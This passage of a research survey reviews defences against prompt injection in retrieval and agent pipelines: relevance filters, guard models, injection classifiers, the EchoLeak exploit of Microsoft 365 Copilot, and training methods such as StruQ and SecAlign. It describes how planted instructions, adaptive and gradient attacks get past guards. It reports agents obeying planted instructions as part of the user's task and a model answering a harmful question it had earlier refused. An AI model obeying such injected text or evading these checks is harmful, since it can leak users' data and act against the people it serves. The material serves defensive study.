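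where sim(*q*, *C*) is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the set. In practice, therefore, it is a relevance score of much the same kind as the retriever's. Var(*C*) is the average squared distance of the spans from that centre, and it penalises spans that don't fit with the others. The setting α, which is 0.4 in the experiments, determines how much this penalty counts.

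Suppose, using invented values, that a set of legitimate spans has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and a variance of 0.3. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.51 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.39. If adding the hotel owner's instruction lowered the similarity to 0.7 and raised the variance to 0.5, the score would fall to 0.34 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, so the set without the instruction would be chosen.

Trying every possible set would take too long, so MINE starts with equal weights on all spans and adjusts them over 20 steps to raise the score. It then keeps the spans with the highest weights, five for short texts and 40 for long ones, and puts the most relevant first.

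The variance term provides much of MINE's security. With Llama-3.2-3B on short texts, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time when MINE used relevance alone and 0.5% of the time when it used both terms.

Phan and colleagues tested it on four datasets. Inj-SQuAD and Inj-TriviaQA contain short texts with injected instructions and a question about each text. They built LC-Inj-SQuAD by expanding 694 of the Inj-SQuAD texts to about 4,000 words each. They also used 510 cases from InjecAgent, in which a hostile tool result is meant to make an agent call a tool of the attacker's choice. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five fixed types of attack except where marked "adaptive".

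| Test | Correct answers, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Correct answers, MINE | Attack success, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inj-SQuAD | 39.4% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 0.6% |
| Inj-TriviaQA | 40.1% | 68.2% | 94.0% | 0.5% |
| LC-Inj-SQuAD | 29.9% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 0.4% |
| InjecAgent | – | 96.5% | – | 2.1% |
| Inj-SQuAD, adaptive attack | 13.7% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 4.8% |
| LC-Inj-SQuAD, adaptive attack | 2.9% | 98.9% | 65.1% | 23.2% |

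On Inj-SQuAD texts without an injection, the filter lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.5% to 92.2%. On InjecAgent, an older filter called RAGDefender stopped slightly more attacks, with only 1.0% succeeding.

The adaptive attacker knew MINE's algorithm and all its settings, and wrote hostile text that matched the topic of the document. On long texts, this raised attack success from 0.4% to 23.2%. One likely reason is that MINE keeps 40 spans from a long text, which leaves more room for a hostile one. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack. That depends on what counts as usable, since repeating the user's request after a short document gave 80.0% correct answers and 16.3% attack success. They designed the attack themselves, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

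The attack exposes a basic limit of selecting by relevance. Attackers already have a reason to make a text resemble the question, so that the retriever finds it, and this resemblance also helps the text get past MINE. The texts that Chang and colleagues optimised for retrieval would be an informative test of MINE. Planted falsehoods are a harder case because they are relevant by design. Phan and colleagues note that MINE addresses a different problem, and their tests contained only injected instructions. MINE would probably keep a false claim that a rival hotel had closed, whereas a vote could reject it if enough other pages mentioned that the hotel was open.

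### Retrieval from a clean collection

Retrieval can make an aligned model less safe even when nobody has planted a hostile passage. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 selected. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 9.2% with it. The share was still 7.9% when the retrieved documents were safe, so harmful documents do not explain most of the increase. An and colleagues suggest that safe text on a related subject can lead a model to draw on harmful information from its training.

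A document that is safe in itself, such as an encyclopedia article on explosives, can also contain the answer to a harmful question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these explanations in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by giving five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless articles. The table gives the share of questions for which the model supplied the correct harmful answer.

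| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Articles on the topic only | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model was much more likely to give the answer when the prompt contained it. Articles that were on topic but didn't contain the answer changed accuracy slightly in two models and reduced it in the other three.

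Indira Saravanan and Fraser also counted answers as harmful when at least two of three guards (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) flagged them. By this measure, on-topic articles made Qwen clearly less safe than it was without documents. Phi became slightly less safe, and the other three models stayed near or below their original level. In one case, Qwen refused a question without documents, but when given on-topic articles, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then supplied one anyway. The effect that An and colleagues found with safe documents therefore seems to depend on the model.

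The guards' verdicts should be treated with some caution because presentation can easily sway them. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. The accuracy figures do not depend on these guards. Another model scored accuracy, and people agreed with its scores on at least 95 of 100 examples.

The low rates with random articles are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because models often declined when the documents lacked the information and might not refuse if they had it. A developer who tested the travel company's generator with irrelevant pages could easily think it was behaving safely when it only lacked the information to answer.

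Neither voting nor relevance filtering is designed to stop harmful answers that come from genuine pages. If several pages contain the same harmful answer, that answer wins the vote, and a relevance filter is likely to select the passages that contain it. The generator's refusal rate without documents poorly predicts how it behaves in the pipeline. Qwen gave fewer correct harmful answers than Gemma when neither had documents, but more when the answer was in the prompt.

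## Guard models that read retrieved text and tool results

The travel company could show a guard the retrieved pages as well as the question and the draft. The guard could use the pages as context for judging the question or the draft, or it could check the pages themselves and remove a planted instruction before the generator reads it. General-purpose safety guards have done poorly in tests of both uses.

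### Flip rate

If a company places a guard directly in front of the generator, the guard reads the finished prompt, which combines the question with several retrieved passages, even if no one intended the guard to read them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* measures how often adding harmless passages changes the guard's verdict.

Let *x* be the question and *x*ᵣ the question with its passages. An input guard *flips* on a question if g(*x*) and g(*x*ᵣ) are different labels. Its *flip rate* over *N* questions is

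FR = (number of questions where g(*x*) ≠ g(*x*ᵣ)) / *N*

For an output guard, the comparison is between g(*x*, *y*) and g(*x*ᵣ, *y*), with the same draft *y* in both cases.

Nobody has to label the questions to measure a flip rate, so it is cheap to compute. But it does not measure accuracy, and a guard that passed everything would have a flip rate of zero. The effect on safety depends on how many flips turn a right verdict into a wrong one. If every question is harmful and *n* is the share of flips that go from right to wrong, the false negative rate rises by

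FR · *n* − FR · (1 − *n*) = FR · (2*n* − 1)

When *n* is one half, new mistakes and corrections cancel out.

### Harmless documents

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. They used BM25 to pick five Wikipedia passages for each question, as An and colleagues had done when they tested generators. Eight models then wrote 54,179 responses with the passages in their prompts. The five guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers used as guards by giving them Llama Guard's prompt.

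| | Checks on questions | Checks on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable guard on questions, changing its verdict on 24% of them. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so its false negative rate rose by about 19 percentage points (0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10)). The average rise across the five guards was 7.3 points, and Llama Guard 4 accounts for roughly half of that.

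On responses, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. By contrast, the smaller gpt-oss model fell from second most stable on questions to least stable on responses. A developer therefore cannot use a guard's stability on one to predict its stability on the other. The 64% figure is less certain than the 72% because the responses had no labels and the researchers checked only 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guard.

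A single passage caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few. But the extra passages made some guards much less safe, because more of their flips on harmful questions went from right to wrong. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on these questions went in that direction, so its new mistakes and its corrections nearly balanced. With ten passages, the share was 95%. Llama Guard 3's share rose from 50% to 75%.

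Guards also flipped when the passages were irrelevant. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, the flip rate on responses fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the guards, and Llama Guard 4 flipped on more questions than before. Switching from BM25 to an embedding retriever lowered most flip rates but left a substantial number of flips. Some of the effect may come from the template that joins the passages to the question, since it is present regardless of what the passages contain.

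### A bias towards "safe"

The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from two benchmarks of requests that guards tend to block by mistake. Input guards changed their verdicts on about 14% of the questions, but this time only 33% of the changes were from right to wrong.

A flip from right to wrong means a change from "unsafe" to "safe" on a harmful question and the reverse on a harmless one, so 72% of the flips on harmful questions and 67% of those on harmless ones were towards "safe". Because the passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" in nearly the same proportion of flips whether or not the question was harmful, the results suggest the guards were not using the passages to interpret the questions more accurately.

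The researchers propose that guards may associate informational text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. The first explanation also fits the results of Eiras and colleagues, who found that guards often passed harmful answers after harmless additions. A stricter threshold might offset part of the bias towards "safe", but about three in ten flips went towards "unsafe", so no single adjustment would undo all the flips.

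Two attempted remedies helped little. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses. With the same setting, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases. Rewriting the guards' prompts to mention that retrieved documents might be present, and to tell the guards to ignore them, lowered flip rates on responses for all five guards and on questions for three.

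However, the new prompt also increased the share of flips that went from right to wrong for four of the five input guards, so a guard can flip less often and still miss more attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose a guard's flip rate falls from 10% to 8% while the share of its flips that are harmful rises from 70% to 80%. After subtracting the flips that correct an error, the increase in its false negative rate grows from 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 points to 8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.8 points.

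These experiments covered only five guards and one document collection. Stability also varied with the model that wrote the response. Responses from Google's Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20b.

### Whether a guard should see the pages

The results favour hiding the retrieved pages from a guard that decides whether a question or a draft is harmful. A request for help with a crime is equally harmful whatever is on the Wikipedia pages retrieved with it. The researchers rely on this assumption when they count a flip as a failure, and they apply it only to general-purpose guards, whose verdicts should not need specialised knowledge. Hiding the pages also keeps any hostile text in them from reaching the guard directly.

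Other checks require reading the pages, such as catching an omission like the missing cancellation fee or stopping a planted instruction before it reaches the generator. The company could split the checks between two models. A guard would judge the question and the draft for harmful content without seeing the pages, and a separate checker would read the pages to look for planted instructions or facts missing from the draft. A page that distracted the checker could not then change the guard's verdict on harmful content. This arrangement requires an extra model call and still depends on the checker recognising planted instructions.

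### Chat-safety guards as injection filters

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether safety guards can do that with INFUSE, a benchmark of 40 tasks such as fixing bugs and setting up software. An agent works on each task in an isolated container, running one terminal command at a time. The researchers planted 56 attacks in the files, settings, archives and program output that the agent might read. The attacks were meant to steal or alter data, gain extra privileges, weaken safeguards or install untrusted software.

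Without any defence, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across 19 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues do not count the figure as evidence of robustness. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3% and often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, carrying out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs.

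The researchers compared defences on five agent models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. In the guard tests, software sent each piece of outside text to Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard and asked whether the text contained an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. If the guard answered yes, the agent received a placeholder instead of the text. The figures below for paraphrasing and markers are calculated from the published reductions.

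| Defence | Average attack success | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% | 14.4 |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% | 16.3 |
| Markers around outside text | 25.7% | 32.5 |
| Explicit instructions to the agent | 14.3% | 43.9 |

Each guard prevented about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. One likely reason they missed the rest is that their developers trained them to recognise harmful requests and replies in a conversation, whereas some of these attacks involve only a small change to a project's settings, which looks like ordinary programming work. The guards also had to answer a question in an unfamiliar format. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well they moderate chat, but better evidence of how well they work as ready-made injection filters, a use that Nguyen and colleagues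 say is commonly recommended.

The explicit instructions told the agent to follow only the user's request, which the software enclosed in brackets, and to ignore instructions in anything it read later. A short reminder followed every piece of outside text. This defence takes much less computation than a second model, and it prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. With the small Qwen3-4B as the agent, only 1.4% still succeeded.

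Marking outside text worked less well. The software put labels identifying the source before and after each piece of outside text, and added a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft (2025) describes a related technique, Spotlighting, which can also insert a special character throughout the untrusted text or encode all of it, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request.

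Paraphrasing raised attack success by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The agent's own model did the paraphrasing and was told to remove commands but preserve code, file paths and structured data exactly, so an instruction inside a code comment or a settings file might pass through unchanged.

With explicit instructions, completion of legitimate tasks rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. One explanation for the gains is that these agents stopped working on the attacker's task. A developer would need to test the chosen model before assuming that the instructions won't reduce task completion.

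### Limits of the INFUSE comparison

The 58.2% baseline comes from tasks the researchers selected because attacks on them often worked. It is nearly three times the average for the full benchmark, so the reductions in the table should not be applied to ordinary use.

The researchers also did not test all the defences on the same tasks. For four of the five models, they tried explicit instructions, markers and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks. This probably does not explain why explicit instructions did better. In the full benchmark, attacks succeeded less often on each of the three missing tasks than on any of the seven, so leaving those three out is more likely to have favoured the guards.

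A more serious limit is that the attacks were fixed templates. The 14.3% rate applies to attackers who do not adjust their text to the agent's instructions, and it could be higher for attackers who do.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge that counted successful attacks, was also unreliable. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied with the attack. Its usual error rate is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which judges had disagreed. Still, the true attack success rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

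All the defence tests used one simple agent framework. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools, with the same models but no added defence. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. The commercial frameworks may well offer more protection, though probably not as much as this drop suggests. Some attacks that had succeeded once would have failed on a second attempt anyway. Some agents also did badly on the user's tasks in the new setting. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of them in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, and an agent that fails early may never reach the planted text.

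### Permissions and further training in the same benchmark

Nguyen and colleagues also tested adapted versions of two controls that limit an agent's commands without judging the text it reads. Progent permits only the kinds of command that the user's task needs, and CaMeL restricts where data may go according to a policy derived from the user's request. The table shows attack success for each model on 200 combinations of attack and task.

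| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL-style control | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither control clearly reduced attack success, and the only change distinguishable from chance was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 54.0% to 17.0%.

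These results are weaker evidence against permissions than they seem. The judge counted a run as compromised if the planted instruction influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the agent did not achieve the attacker's aim. A control that blocked the harmful command without changing the agent's decision might therefore have counted as a failure. Terminal commands are also hard to restrict, because the agent needs permission to edit files for its legitimate work and many of the attacks require only an edit. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which do not reproduce the full CaMeL design.

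Training the agent's model further had a clearer effect. On 400 combinations, SecAlign training lowered attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.6% to 7.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. This training affects what the agent does after reading hostile text, whereas the guards had to remove the text before the agent read it.

### A small filter for retrieved text

The poor results for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard might reflect their training more than a general limit of filters. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a filter built to detect prompt injection in retrieved text. It has about 0.5 billion parameters and runs on the user's own hardware, between the retriever and the generator. It reads the question and the retrieved text together, writes a short explanation, and labels the pair as safe, suspicious or a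 malicious instruction.

A 35-billion-parameter model generated 5,233 training and test examples, covering planted instructions, poisoned collections, attempts to redefine the assistant's role, and theft of personal data. A larger model from another family relabelled each one without access to the original label. The two labels matched for 95.0% of the examples, and Rai trained the filter only on examples where they matched.

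Rai compared the filter with five alternatives on 659 held-out examples. The last column gives results on an additional 120 pairs of documents, in which the same sentence is legitimate in one and hostile in the other. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it labels both documents correctly.

| Detector | Hostile examples caught | Harmless examples flagged | Both halves of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
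| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| The filter's base model, untrained | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Rai's filter | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Llama Guard flagged harmless examples slightly more often than hostile ones, which supports the view that training for chat safety does not transfer to this task. Prompt Guard 1 caught most attacks but also flagged most of the ordinary instructions in the harmless documents. Rai's training on specialised examples raised the share of attacks that the same base model caught from 11.6% to 99.4%.

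It is less clear that reading the question mattered. With the question removed, the filter still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless examples. When Rai paired each document with an unrelated question, detection was still 99.0%, but false alarms rose to 8.5%. The question seems mainly to help the filter recognise legitimate instructions. Similarly, Jia and colleagues' DeBERTa classifier did fairly well on tool results without reading the higher-priority instruction.

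The paired test doesn't settle whether a detector needs to see the question, because detectors read the whole document, and the text around the shared sentence differs between the halves of a pair. A detector without the question can therefore label the two halves differently. Rai argues that such detectors cannot do well on the test because they must give the shared sentence the same label both times, but ProtectAI's classifier got more than half of the pairs right without the question.

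The same model generated the training and test examples. No test document was a near-copy of a training one, but some attack wording appeared in both sets. Rai states that the headline figures apply only to data of this kind and that the filter was not tested against adaptive attackers. The 99.4% therefore measures how well the filter recognises attacks from a familiar source, and the hotel owner's text might look quite different. Hostile text might also influence the explanation that the filter writes before its label.

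Rai also tested the filter on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, an existing benchmark of false statements designed to make a RAG system give a wrong answer. The filter flagged only 0.7% of them, whereas the untrained base model had flagged 14.3%, so training the filter to detect instructions apparently made it less likely to flag other content. Rai presents this as a limit of the filter's intended scope and recommends a separate check on facts.

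If the travel company checked each of five passages separately, false alarms would remove at least one harmless passage from about 12% of answers, again assuming independent errors. The filter took 293 to 404 milliseconds for a typical single request, mostly because of the written explanation, while Rai had aimed for less than 100.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a deployed assistant that can search a user's emails and files, already had a classifier for injected instructions when the security firm Aim Security found an attack that got past it. The firm named the flaw EchoLeak. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have used a single email to make Copilot send out sensitive information, even if the recipient never opened the message or clicked on anything.

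INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected any customers and that the company was adding more layers of defence.

EchoLeak shows that an attack can defeat a production classifier, but not how often this happens, because there is no public count of the attacks the classifier stopped. The attack also got past Copilot's safeguards against sending data out through links and images, so the classifier was not the only protection that failed.

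The following month, Microsoft described its current classifier, Prompt Shields, as a *probabilistic* defence, one that makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. Microsoft therefore designs its systems assuming that some injections will get through. It also uses *deterministic* defences, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot work whatever the model does. For example, software can block a known method of sending data out, or access controls can keep certain files away from Copilot. Where these defences are not enough, Microsoft asks the user to approve the action, as when Copilot drafts an email but leaves the user to send it.

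A deterministic block covers only the routes its designers have identified. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed three further bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. Together, the bugs could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after the user clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address.

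## Training the reader to ignore embedded instructions

A classifier like Copilot's will miss some injections, which then reach the model behind it. The travel company can train its reader to carry out the customer's request and to treat instructions in the draft as text to read. The explicit instructions that worked well in INFUSE had a similar aim, but training changes the model's weights instead of its prompt.

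### Instruction tuning and single-task readers

A base model only continues text. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on instructions paired with good responses. A developer can then describe almost any task in a sentence and expect the model to attempt it. This makes the model useful as a reader but also exposes it to injection. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) calls standard instruction tuning a core contributor to the problem because it leads models to follow instructions anywhere in their input.

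In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model for a single task, so it learned that task without learning to follow instructions in general. Such a model should treat an instruction inside a document as part of the text. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate below 1% for Jatmo, but they don't break this figure down by type of attack, so it isn't evidence that Jatmo resists an adaptive attacker.

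The method is inflexible because a company needs a separate model for every task. A reader trained to summarise drafts could not also answer a customer's follow-up question. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) applied the method to models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters on consumer-grade hardware by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices.

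Skipping instruction tuning does not guarantee safety. Munir and colleagues found that base models wrote vulnerable programs about as often as instruction-tuned ones when a comment called for insecure code. Code usually does what the comment above it describes, so a model that has only learned to continue text may still write the insecure code. Jatmo's resistance is probably also due partly to its narrow training.

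### Reserved markers and ranked sources

StruQ keeps a general-purpose model but gives it two separate inputs, a trusted prompt and untrusted data. Software joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each part begins. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, because some attacks imitate the format of a prompt to make the original task look finished.

The markers have no effect unless the model learns what they mean. Chen and colleagues left a random half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they altered only the examples that included data, adding an instruction from a different example to that data, sometimes with counterfeit markers. The correct response *y*⁺ is always the one to the original prompt, and training minimises

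L = −log p(*y*⁺ | *x*)

where *x* is the whole input, including any added instruction. No one has to write attacks by hand.

The test used two models and 208 texts, with an injection that told the model to print a certain word. The "ordinary" columns show results for the same base models after standard instruction tuning.

| Test | Llama-7B, ordinary | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
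|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, strongest handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attack success, injections that another model wrote for each text | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attack success, injections optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Responses preferred to a reference model's | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

In an adaptive handwritten attack, Chen and colleagues tried to get near-copies of the markers past their own filter, and succeeded at most 1% of the time. The optimised attacks succeeded much more often, and the gradient method, which requires access to the model's weights, still worked in more than half of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the optimised injections being tailored to each task, whereas the training injections were unrelated to it. The training barely changed the model's ordinary performance.

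Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy a few months after StruQ. It extends the same idea to more than two levels of priority. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of their method and report that OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. In the travel pipeline, the draft would rank last, but only if the software labels it correctly. If the software pastes the draft into the customer's message, the hotel owner's instruction gets the customer's rank.

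### Preference pairs

StruQ trains the model only on the right response. *SecAlign* (2024) pairs that response with the one the attacker wanted and trains the model to prefer the right one. In one example, the prompt is to write a Python function for the task in the data. The data contains the task, determining whether a number is prime, followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The model learns to prefer writing the function over answering the question about dinosaurs.

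Let *y*⁺ be the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability for a fixed copy made before this training began. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts.

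At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the fixed copy gives the function a probability of 0.2 and the dinosaur answer 0.4, and that training changes these to 0.4 and 0.1. The function is now twice as likely and the dinosaur answer a quarter as likely. With β = 1, the expression inside σ is log 2 + log 4 = log 8, so σ is 8/9 and the loss falls to 0.12. (These values are invented, and real probabilities for whole responses are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

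According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success of handwritten attacks and a standard gradient attack to nearly zero. The paper also presents stronger attacks, designed around the model's architecture, that break defences of this type.

A later version, Meta-SecAlign, varies the position of the injection and uses responses the model itself generated. In *LOCALALIGN*, Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with data similar to its training data. Fixed attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time without a defence, 9.1% with StruQ and 1.4% with Meta-SecAlign. For a gradient attack adapted to imitate the markers, the rates were 92.3%, 11.5% and 2.4%. Meta-SecAlign's scores on four tests of ordinary ability stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, but its score on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, fell from 80.3% to 75.2%.

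### Wrong answers that resemble the right one

An answer about dinosaurs looks nothing like a Python function, so a model can easily learn to avoid it. Real attackers often want an answer much closer to the right one. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) itself gives the example of a restaurant owner who uses an injection to promote the restaurant. In that example, as in the hotel case, the right and wrong answers may differ only by a name.

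LocalAlign starts from a model trained with Meta-SecAlign and adds training examples in which the injected instruction resembles the original. A model writes each injected instruction to be of the same general kind as the original, so that it can apply to the same data but should produce a different answer. For example, if the original asks whether a forecast is sunny and the right answer is "True", the injected instruction might ask whether it is rainy, and the answer would be "False". Generating each example takes one step. Gong and colleagues estimate that training on gradient attacks instead would take 31,928 GPU-hours, about 6,400 times as much as their standard training run.

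They also give the hardest pairs more weight. For each pair *i*, they compute the margin

*m*ᵢ = log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*)

and replace SecAlign's fixed β with

βᵢ = β₀ · exp(λ · tanh((μ − *m*ᵢ) / *s*))

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch. The function tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no single pair can dominate. With an invented λ of 0.5, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation below the mean gets 1.46 times the usual β, and one that far above gets 0.68 times.

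The table shows attack success on data unlike the training data. HotpotQA and Qasper contain questions about documents, and InjecAgent tests agents that use tools. The figures for fixed attacks are for the most successful of several attack types. The adaptive attacks imitate the markers.

| Model and test | Attacks | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Fixed | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
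| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Adaptive | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | Fixed | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | Adaptive | 87.0% | 56.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, InjecAgent | Fixed | 76.0% | 43.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, InjecAgent | Adaptive | 80.0% | 68.2% | 15.7% |

Meta-SecAlign's rate of 1.4% on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a new application. LocalAlign transfers much better, though nearly a quarter of the adaptive attacks on HotpotQA still worked. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, as many travel questions do.

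Gong and colleagues support their explanation by reporting that, under Meta-SecAlign, the model was more likely to give the attacker's answer when that answer was closer to the right one. The correlation was weak, at −0.22, so closeness accounted for only about 5% of the variation. The more convincing evidence is that retraining without the near-miss examples raised attack success on Qasper from 7% to 27%.

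The paper describes performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to the original model's, but some scores fell noticeably. Llama's IFEval score dropped from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, dropped from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of this loss was already present after Meta-SecAlign training.

The training gave little protection against planted falsehoods. On three sets of questions with corrupted evidence, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time without a defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign.

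### Reasoning about each instruction

*Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces InstruCoT, which changes both the training data and the model's response. The training examples contain injections in the user's message as well as in outside data, and some of these injections stay close to the application's normal subject. The model learns to write an analysis before it answers, in which it lists every instruction in its input, judges whether each one conflicts with the system prompt, and decides which to follow.

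Chang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method resisted indirect injections that tried to change the model's behaviour. ISE is a form of instruction hierarchy that builds a source's rank into the model's representation of that source's text. TopicAttack leads gradually from the document's subject to the injected request.

| Method | Attacks resisted, average of ten | TopicAttack resisted |
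|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| ISE | 72.9% | 21.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 85.9% | 71.0% |
| InstruCoT without the written analysis | 60.1% | 15.1% |
| InstruCoT | 93.4% | 87.7% |

On average, more than half of the improvement came from the training examples alone, but against TopicAttack, where the injection blends into the surrounding text, nearly all of it came from the written analysis. All ten attacks were fixed, so these results do not show how the defence would perform if an attacker tried to mislead the analysis itself. A judge preferred InstruCoT's ordinary responses to a reference model's in 82.9% of cases, a higher rate than for any competing defence. However, the model has to write its analysis before every answer, which takes extra time and computing power.

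### The same attack in a different wrapper

The travel company's reader receives its draft as a message from another model, and training on attacks that arrive in other forms may not carry over. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) tested this in *TRACER* with school mathematics problems. They counted an attack as successful if the model had solved a problem and then got it wrong after seeing the hostile text. Six versions of a model trained only against hostile follow-up messages failed 18% of the time when attacks arrived as follow-up messages and 53% of the time when the same attacks arrived as retrieved documents.

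TRACER therefore varies the wrapper during training. The model solves a problem, receives hostile text in a wrapper such as a retrieved document or a tool result, and answers again. Half of the reward for the second answer depends on reaching the right result by valid steps. The other half depends on keeping sound points from the first solution, changing the answer only for valid evidence, and being brief. About 15% of the added texts are harmless, so that the model does not learn to reject everything.

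A further loss compares the two solutions token by token. Let *p*⁰ be the model's probabilities for the next token in the first solution, *p*ᶜ the corresponding probabilities after the attack, and *z*⁰ the token it originally wrote. The loss at that position is

ℓ = α · KL(*p*⁰ ‖ *p*ᶜ) − (1 − α) · log *p*ᶜ(*z*⁰)

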